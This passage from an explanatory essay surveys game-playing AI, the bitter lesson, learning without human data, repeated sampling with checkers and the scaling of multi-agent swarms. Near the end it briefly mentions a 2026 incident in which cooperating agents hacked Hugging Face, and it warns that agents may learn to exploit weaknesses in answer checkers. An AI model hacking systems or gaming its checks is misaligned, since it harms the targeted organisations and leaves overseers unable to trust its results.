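Knowledge of chess mattered as well. An earlier version of Deep Blue, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, had lost to Kasparov in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips. But they considered the search good enough already and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position where the search stops. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, partly to fix weaknesses exposed in the first match and in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue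 never played Kasparov with only one of the two improvements, so nobody can say how much of the victory came from speed.

### How search and learning improve each other

Go was much harder for this approach. With about 250 legal moves in a typical position, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need 22 days to examine every sequence of three moves by each side. It would also have no good way to score the resulting positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn to judge positions.

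The original AlphaGo had two neural networks. DeepMind trained the first to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. DeepMind trained the second to predict who would win. During a game, the first network narrowed the search to plausible moves and the second evaluated the positions the search reached.

AlphaGo Zero combined both jobs in one network, which started with random parameters and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of search and learning:

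1. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. Each time, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and updates the average value of every move along the way.
3. It chooses a move according to how often it explored each one.
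4. At the end of the game, the program applies the rules to determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
6. The new network guides the search in the next games.

In the second step, the program has to divide its attention between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each point it follows the move with the highest priority:

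Priority = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the program has explored it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has explored 100 continuations. A heavily explored move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and N = 60 has a priority of about 0.57. A less explored move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and N = 9 has a priority of 0.65, so the program explores it next, even though its average value is slightly lower.

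The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to predict those moves improves its first guesses, and the next search starts from them. The final result of each game keeps errors from building up, because a network that misjudges positions will predict the wrong winners.

The effect is visible in the Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing its first choice without any search, was rated 3,055, so it would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But training had made the network alone almost as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which used both its networks and a search on 176 graphics chips to beat the European champion.

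### Predicting human moves and playing well

To find out what human examples contribute, Silver and his co-authors trained a second network with the same design on games from an online Go server. They compared it with the self-play network after three days of training, using professional games that neither had been trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
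| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves and played better at first. But the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and became far stronger. Training a network to predict human moves rewards it for reproducing human mistakes, whereas self-play rewards it for winning. According to a sentence in the preprint, the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

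The experiment doesn't show that human examples are harmful in general. The games on the server were by amateurs, and the self-play program could generate as many new games as it needed, 4.9 million in the first three days. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, then lost to a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also kept some features that people had designed, so human games were not the only difference. Still, both experiments are strong evidence that a machine can reach a superhuman level at Go without human examples.

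Without human examples, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about the game, including standard corner sequences, and it later favored some sequences that were new to professionals. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which a chain of stones runs across the board while the opponent chases it, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Ladders may have been easier for people than for AlphaGo Zero because they are easy to explain in words and take a long chain of dependent moves to play out.

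### Fewer positions, more computation

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In their match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards the most promising lines. The paper calls this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search".

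Critics objected that Stockfish had little memory and had to play every move in exactly one minute, instead of managing its own time. DeepMind answered a year later with a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but it didn't use less computation. Each of its four chips could do about 90 trillion operations a second, so it could use up to several billion operations on a single position. Stockfish used a few thousand processor cycles on each. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it needed far more practice than any human. Before the match, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games of chess, which 5,000 chips generated. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would take 5,000 years to play that many.

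Later chess networks relied even more on training and less on search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports on a network with 270 million parameters that learned from 10 million games with positions evaluated by Stockfish, a strong chess program that uses search. The network evaluates each position it could move to, but looks no further ahead. It achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. It did worse against other programs, perhaps because they exploited its weaknesses differently. Larger versions played consistently better. The network learned from the results of Stockfish's search rather than from human judgement.

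*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, as also playing at grandmaster level without search. The network processes a position through only 15 layers before choosing a move. The paper's test against a person is small, a 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100, but it also reports tests on tens of thousands of puzzles.

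A trained network can recognise positions that search tends to misjudge, such as fortresses in chess, which are defensive positions that the stronger side can never break. The stronger side stays ahead as far as the search looks, so the search may score the position as a win for that side. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network that recognises a fortress and finds the only move that reaches it.

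Search still adds a great deal to play at the highest level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on 19 April 2026, and both programs search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that Stockfish now combines its classical search with a small neural network that judges positions, which its developers trained partly on Leela's self-play games. The world's strongest chess program therefore uses the fast search that people associated with Deep Blue, guided by judgement that came largely from machine practice.

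"Brute force" means little as a description of how these programs win. None of them tried every possibility, which is one sense of the term. They all used a lot of computation, which is the other, but AlphaZero's computation produced knowledge, including unfamiliar concepts that researchers later extracted and taught to grandmasters. It's therefore misleading to contrast AlphaZero with a program that understands the game.

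### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, based his case for scaling on this kind of history. AI researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but progress later levels off, and a method that uses more computation eventually overtakes these programs. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He saw the same pattern in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

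Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton suggests. He describes it as a simpler approach based on search, but its engineers had spent most of the year before the rematch adding and tuning chess knowledge. AlphaZero fits his lesson better. AlphaGo Zero's developers had used the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected to turn each training example into eight. AlphaZero did not use this fact and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, although AlphaZero had trained on about four times as many games.

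Better learning methods also mattered. In another experiment, the AlphaGo Zero team trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network improved play by over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Sutton could accept this, because he objects to building in knowledge of the task, not to inventing better learning methods. But "more computation" is only part of the explanation, because people also had to find the methods that made the computation useful.

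Sutton's bitter lesson is about search together with learning, so the failure of naive search outside toy problems doesn't refute it. The physicist Michael Nielsen sums the lesson up as the victory of "brute force computation, notably search and learning", which stretches "brute force" to cover methods that exist to avoid trying everything. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks the better question of which kinds of problem the lesson holds for. Learning needs feedback, and most problems provide it much less readily than chess does.

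### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Language models start as the original AlphaGo did, by learning to predict what people do. Körber and colleagues expect such models to remain on a human scale, but concede that one trained on everything people ever wrote or said might outsmart every individual who ever lived. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test on a small scale whether a model can outperform all the people it learns from.

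Zhang and colleagues took about a billion chess games from Lichess and trained models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They didn't give the models the rules or any indication of which moves were good. They then measured each model's strength in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

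The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choice. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as the players in its data did, and near 0 it almost always chooses the most common move.

| Highest rating in the training data | Approximate rating of the model near temperature 0 |
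|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450–1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on its data |

Two of the models had become better than any player they learned from. Sampling at a low temperature can do this because, in effect, the players vote and their individual errors cancel out. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a certain position, while the other 60% split evenly among ten different mistakes. A typical player gets the position right 40% of the time, as does a model at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, so the right move has 0.16 against a total of 0.036 for the mistakes, and the model plays it 82% of the time. Near 0, it plays the right move almost every time.

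Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of the players choose the same bad move, the model near temperature 0 will choose it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the third model's result. They measured less variety in the moves of the group that included stronger players, so there were fewer scattered errors for voting to remove.

The improvement came mainly from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, which is that they play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

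Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model can combine the skills of different specialists. If one player is excellent in openings and another in endgames, and each plays randomly the rest of the time, a model that imitates both at low temperature can play both phases well. A language model might similarly combine a doctor's knowledge with a lawyer's and outperform both on a question of medical law.

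The gain is limited, though. A rating of 1500 is typical for a Lichess player and far too low to beat a serious chess program. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Their experiment shows that an imitator can beat its teachers, but the result is consistent with Körber and colleagues' view of how large the advantage is likely to be.

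### Models built to predict people

Some researchers do want a machine to reproduce human errors. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. The researchers further trained Llama, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did.

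Centaur is meant to predict what people choose, while a game program is meant to win. Suppose people can choose between two slot machines, and 70% pick the one with the better odds. Centaur should predict a 70% chance of that choice. A system designed to win money should choose the better machine every time, which would make it a poor model of people. Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most likely choice, which improved the chess models' play but would make Centaur's predictions less accurate.

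Predicting human choices also doesn't require thinking like a human. In a critique of Centaur, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it outside the original experiments and reported that it could recall a list of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur had learned to imitate human choices without acquiring the memory limits that influence many of them. The Go experiment also showed that predicting people and outperforming them are different abilities, since the network that was worse at predicting professionals was much better at beating them.

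### Training with little human data

Language models can go beyond imitation if they can learn from feedback like the result of a game. Mathematics and programming often provide such feedback, because a computer can check a final answer or run code.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that had learned to predict text but was given no human examples of how to reason (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program rewarded it for correct answers and for using the right format. During this training, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt in a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It learned to write longer solutions and check its own work, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, since nothing in its reward favoured clarity. DeepSeek added some human-friendly examples when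 it trained the version for public use.

R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed these too by having one model both set problems and solve them:

1. The model writes a short program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program to get the correct output.
3. The model then attempts a task that hides one part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.
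4. Training rewards it for correct solutions, and for setting problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

The final step keeps the difficulty near the limit of what the model can do, much as AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength. The resulting model's average score on programming and mathematics tests was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

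Other teams extended the method to more practical work. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a software agent by having it insert bugs into real programs and then repair them. The agent improved by 10.4 points on a standard test of fixing real software problems and outperformed an agent trained on bug reports and tests written by people. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions for another copy of itself that could use a search engine. The second copy learned to research answers at least as well as agents trained on human-written questions.

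Names such as "zero" can mislead, because these language models had all first learned from a huge amount of human writing. R1-Zero started from a model already trained on mathematics textbooks and worked solutions, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. Much of the language models' improvement may come from making better use of what they had already learned. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The training seems to have made the Qwen model more likely to use a helpful method it had already learned, such as reasoning in computer code.

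Reinforcement learning could still teach a model something new despite that result, because the test was fairly easy, the training was short, and AlphaGo Zero shows that much longer training can produce abilities from scratch. But experiments that begin with a language model can't show how much a machine needs human examples in fields such as mathematics. That would require starting with random parameters and no human text, and no one has produced a capable general reasoner that way.

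A system can also use human data to get started and then learn mostly from its own attempts. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After learning from ordinary text and code, AlphaProof trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. It then practised on about 80 million problems. Another model had produced these by translating about a million human-written problems into Lean in different ways. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. It relied on people's definitions and problems, but it found most of the proofs it learned from by itself.

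Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated data, from simulations and the real world, may solve the shortage of good human data relatively smoothly. The experiments support this for tasks where a computer can check the result. A reliable checker seems to matter more than human examples.

Reasoning in words may even be a handicap in some domains. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that, as of April 2026, its authors knew of no language model that played competition-level chess by reasoning in language. One older model that simply continued the text of a game was rated about 1700. Networks that learned chess without words had long played at grandmaster level.

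### What the rules of a game provide

Games make it easy to learn without human examples because people have already supplied the scoring, as well as the rules that AlphaZero used in its search. For Go, DeepMind still adapted the scoring by training with a stricter version of the rules, because the usual ways of counting the score don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

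In 2019, DeepMind relaxed one of these requirements with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules in its search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and Go, but it still learned by playing real games, in which a computer enforced the rules and determined the winner.

A two-player game also provides an opponent that improves as the program does, so there is always something to learn from the next game. A scientist has no such opponent, so someone has to choose a question that is neither trivial nor impossible and decide what would count as an answer. Absolute Zero automated the choice of question for short programs by measuring how often the model succeeded, but nobody can measure how often a model would cure a disease if it has never cured one.

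Self-play also depends on very fast feedback. A laboratory running 1,000 one-day experiments at a time would need 120 years to complete as many experiments as AlphaZero played chess games in nine hours.

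## Experiments on running many copies

When a computer can check answers quickly, developers can use the checker in training and also to pick out any attempt that works when they run the finished model thousands of times on the same problem. Independent attempts are the simplest way to use many copies of a mind. The chance that at least one will succeed can be calculated exactly, so they also provide a baseline for judging teams of agents that cooperate.

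### The chance of at least one success

Suppose one attempt solves a problem with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − q, and if the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N. That gives:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (q) | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | Practically certain |
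| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In ten thousand attempts, a model is almost certain to solve a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries on average, but it has only a 1% chance of solving one that it solves once in a million. More copies don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. Otherwise, with ten times as many copies, the model can solve problems on which each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed.

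One copy could also make the attempts one after another, so running independent copies only saves time. If each attempt took a day, one copy would need 27 years to make 10,000 attempts, while 10,000 copies would need a day. Hardly anyone would wait 27 years, so in practice whether a problem gets solved can depend on the number of copies.

### Sampling thousands of answers

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem in a programming competition. It discarded the programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of programs generated raised the share of problems it solved by roughly the same amount.

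In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models of the time. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

A tiny model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, because the test compared only final answers. The same family of models solved none of the programming-competition problems in 10,000 attempts. Their chance of success was too small to matter, though not zero, since a language model gives every possible text some probability.

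On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it shrinks much more slowly, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in 2025. A benchmark's problems vary widely in difficulty, and once the model has solved the easy ones, those that remain have a much smaller q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a test has ten problems with q = 1 in 10, ten with q = 1 in 100, ten with q = 1 in 1,000, and so on, then making ten times as many attempts solves roughly ten more problems, however many the model has already solved.

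### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right answer. At q = 1 in 1,000, a run of 10,000 attempts yields about ten right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. If the answers are proofs in Lean, a proof checker will find all ten, but a majority vote will discard them if any one wrong answer appears more than ten times.

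As with the imitators of weak chess players, voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. Brown's team found that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, but accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by models trained to score answers.

Most checkers fall somewhere between a vote and a proof checker. A software test, for example, lets some faulty programs through. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in 2024 that such errors limit repeated sampling even if computation is free. Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, and assume that right answers always pass. Then:

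Share of accepted answers that are right = q / (q + (1 − q) × f)

If the checker accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers (f) and the model is right half the time (q), 99.9% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only once in a million attempts, the same checker gives a set of accepted answers in which only about one in a thousand is right. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so running more copies produces more accepted answers without making them more reliable. A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore be almost useless on hard ones, which are the ones that matter for superintelligence.

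Proof checkers bring f very close to zero, which is one reason to expect large numbers of copies to help more in mathematics than elsewhere. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. For a proposed drug, a clinical trial may be the only conclusive check, and nobody can run 10,000 trials to find the ten good candidates.

### What reinforcement learning adds to sampling

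Reinforcement learning raises q, but a model without it might match the gain by making more attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue's team concluded that the training had made the models more reliable at solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

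A small example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion. A team at Nvidia led by Mingjie Liu trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 steps, on a wider variety of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the way Yue's team counted successes, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models still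 outperformed the originals.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Since a language model gives every text some probability, one can describe any improvement as greater reliability. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in 10 billion to one in two, the original model could technically already produce it, but would need about 10 billion attempts on average. The results of Yue's team seem to apply to fairly short training runs on models that had already learned a lot from text. In those cases, a few hundred copies can replace some of the training.

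### How agents share work

Independent copies waste much effort when a problem has several steps. Suppose a proof needs ten insights, and a copy has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. A copy then has a one-in-10-billion chance of finding all ten, so even with a million copies, the chance that any of them completes the proof is only 0.01%.

Now suppose a checker can confirm each insight separately. A hundred copies look for the first, and the chance that at least one finds it is 99.997%. All hundred then start from that insight and look for the next. After ten rounds they almost certainly have the proof. So a hundred copies that share checked results would do far better than a million that don't.

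Few problems divide neatly into independent parts. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, where agents can start a step only after they have finished all its prerequisites. When an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on one that is ready. Chai scores each simulated run by the share of steps finished and, separately, by the highest value among those steps. A run can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second. For example, a swarm looking for a better way to train a model might test thousands of variations, but if the best recipe lies at the end of a long chain of improvements, finishing more steps elsewhere doesn't bring the swarm closer to it.

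Developers organise agents in several ways. They can divide the job into parts and give each agent one. They can have a coordinator assign the parts, check the results and combine them. Or they can hold a debate, in which agents propose answers, read each other's arguments and revise. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite evidence that debate does not reliably beat a simple vote. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), who compared debate with voting and other methods, complain that developers of such methods often pursue performance without regard to the resources used.

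Agents that build on each other's work also inherit each other's mistakes, which independent attempts don't. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody checks, a chain of 100 steps is correct only 37% of the time. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten raises the chain's success rate to 90%.

Communication also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Eight agents form 28 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a million form about 500 billion, so agents in a large group can't all talk to each other. The software engineer Fred Brooks made this argument about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations, but agents at each level have to summarise what they hear from the level below. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a crucial detail, the detail has only a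 53% chance of surviving six summaries.

### Small teams on a fixed budget

In one of the most careful experiments on cooperating agents, Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and total computation, and varied only the models and how the agents worked together. They tested 260 combinations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In some teams, the agents worked independently and pooled their results. In others, they talked directly to each other, worked through a central coordinator, or did both.

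| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% with a central coordinator |
| Web browsing | +9.2% with direct exchange between agents |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70%, depending on how the team worked |

These are relative changes, so a team that solved 36% of problems where a single agent solved 20% would count as +80%. A financial question splits easily, since one agent can read about revenue while another looks at costs. All the team designs did worse than a single agent on the planning task, where every action changes what is possible next and each agent had only part of the budget and part of the information.

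Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and nobody reviewed their results, but by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked results before combining them. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks by itself. A 2026 journal article by the same researchers, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reported that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 94% of further test cases, which came from software engineering and command-line work. The article recommends the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law.

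The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what we can learn from the experiment about superintelligence. A company that runs a million copies of a model will use far more computation than one that runs a single copy, and nobody will make the copies share one agent's budget. The experiment shows when it is worthwhile to split a given amount of computation among agents, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when each new agent brings a full budget of its own.

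### What ten times as many agents are worth

The philosopher Toby Ord looked at that question in a September 2026 essay, *Swarm Scaling*, whose main results Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 475*. To match one agent's performance, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in total. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

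Ord describes the loss with λ, a parameter economists use for the "stepping on toes" effect in research teams, where people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. A swarm of N agents using t tokens each performs like a single agent using N^λ × t tokens. If four agents match one agent while using half as many tokens each, then 4^λ × ½ = 1, so λ is 0.5. Ord found that using ten times as many agents helped as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

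| Agents | Worth to one agent, if each tenfold increase gives 3× | If each tenfold increase gives 5× |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times the tokens | 5 times the tokens |
| 100 | 9 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 625 |
| 1,000,000 | 729 | 15,625 |

If the pattern held up to a million agents, they would waste between 98.4% and 99.9% of their tokens compared with a single agent doing all the work. But the single agent would take up to 15,625 times as long, and current models become unreliable on very long tasks. A swarm may therefore still be the only practical way to apply that much computation to one problem.

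In other measurements, too, adding agents beyond a certain point reduced efficiency. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which teams of agents built web applications. As teams grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose, while the total rose throughout. These results concern efficiency on ordinary programming jobs and don't show whether 80 agents could build something that eight could not.

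The optimum may also change as developers improve how the copies are organised. The coding company Cursor had an old and a new swarm each build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that better coordination produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost. People may not have to design that coordination themselves. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, now thinks AI can learn to organise work, though he had expected managing agents to take as much careful construction as building a company.

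### Naam's case that swarms buy speed

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam gives the strongest sceptical reading of this evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He grants that a large group of agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that it gains much less in intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether.

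Naam challenges a common assumption in models of the intelligence explosion, that adding AI researchers greatly speeds up research, so millions of copies would make a great many discoveries. He compares the gains these models assume with experimental results, measuring each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. The experimental gains are already far lower at 100 agents. At a billion agents, which no one has tested, the gains the models assume are orders of magnitude larger.

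Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems. How well they can do this may also depend on the structure of the problems. He would like more experimental data, expects to revise his view as it arrives, and lists developments that would change his mind.

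The mathematics of independent attempts supports Naam up to a point. If a problem's difficulty is measured by the number of zeros in 1/q, going from one copy to ten adds one zero, and going to a billion adds nine. A billion copies are worth nine times Naam's unit, which is very little for the expense. Ord's four-agent result also fits, since the swarm reached the same performance sooner but at twice the cost. Even advocates of parallel agents emphasize speed first, as in the letter *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, though it also presents them as a new way to improve performance.

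The financial tasks fit this pattern less well. Teams did much better than a single agent with the same total computation, so cooperation improved the quality of the results and not only their speed. The example of the ten insights shows how this can happen. When agents can check and share partial results, problems that were hopeless for independent copies become easy, and the gain is much larger than a few orders of magnitude.

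Ord draws a different lesson from similar evidence. He had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but found that it was not. According to Clark, swarms suffer about as much from "stepping on toes" as human teams do. Human science has made a great deal of progress despite that handicap. Ord and Naam disagree partly about what to measure. Ord's λ measures how much single-agent thinking a swarm can replace, while Naam asks how many harder problems the swarm then solves, and that number may grow slowly even when λ is high.

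Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, finds the argument interesting but questions how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

### The case for a superhuman collective

A group can be far more capable than any of its members, as human institutions show. Genewein and colleagues expect that human-level agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated companies, that would solve problems beyond any single agent, just as a research institute tackles problems that no one scholar could. A group can divide a problem among members with different skills and work around the limits of each, such as how much text a model can consider at once. Specialisation also frees time. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

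Genewein and colleagues also think groups of AI agents could be better organised than groups of people. A human chief executive can speak to only a few people in a day, so large companies need many layers of management. An AI executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove most of those layers and the loss of detail between them. Alternatively, agents could coordinate through prices and auctions, as people do in markets. They cite *Economy of Minds* (Qi and colleagues, 2026), on agents that interact economically. If such arrangements work well, they think a group's capability might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster.

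Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that intelligence has always been social. They attribute earlier jumps in intelligence to new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the whole system did more than he could. Evans et al. expect the next jump to come from billions of people and agents working together, and reject the idea of a single giant mind.

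Evans and colleagues also cite evidence that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, write as if several people with different views were arguing, questioning and checking each other. They call this a "society of thought". When researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models did better on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also developed more of it by themselves.

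This finding seems to support a different conclusion from the one Evans and colleagues draw. The argument takes place within one model, which writes one sentence after another with access to everything written so far, so it counts as a single agent by the definitions Kim and colleagues use. The result is good evidence that considering several points of view improves reasoning, but a single agent can do that without the overhead of messages between agents.

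*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but sceptical reply, identifies the comparison with humanity as the core of the argument. The comparison is weaker than it looks. People specialise partly because nobody has time to master every field, but a single language model can already combine a doctor's knowledge with a lawyer's. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents in today's groups are often only superficially specialised, since they are the same general model given different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. They leave open whether a group of near-identical models can gain much from cooperation.

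Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies estimate a quantity and take the average, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. Compared with one copy, the variance of the average's error is:

Remaining variance = ρ + (1 − ρ) / N

With ρ = 0.1, averaging a hundred copies reduces the variance to 10.9% of its original value, and averaging a million reduces it to 10.0001%. No number of copies can reduce it more than ten fully independent estimators would. A group with different training, data or tools would have a lower correlation, so variety could help more than another million copies of the same model.

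None of these objections shows that a superhuman collective is impossible. On the financial tasks, a team outperformed its best member on equal terms, though on a small scale. Clark also cites a 2026 incident in which agents worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face as a case where a group did more than its members could have done separately. But neither example shows a group of agents outperforming large groups of human experts across nearly all subjects, which is the standard Genewein and colleagues set.

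### From hundreds of agents to millions

The formula for independent attempts holds for any number of copies, but the checker becomes unreliable at large numbers. If it passes one wrong answer in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a false success, and a million attempts have a 63% chance. A test that seems perfect in a small experiment may therefore fail in a large one, especially if the agents learn to exploit its weaknesses.

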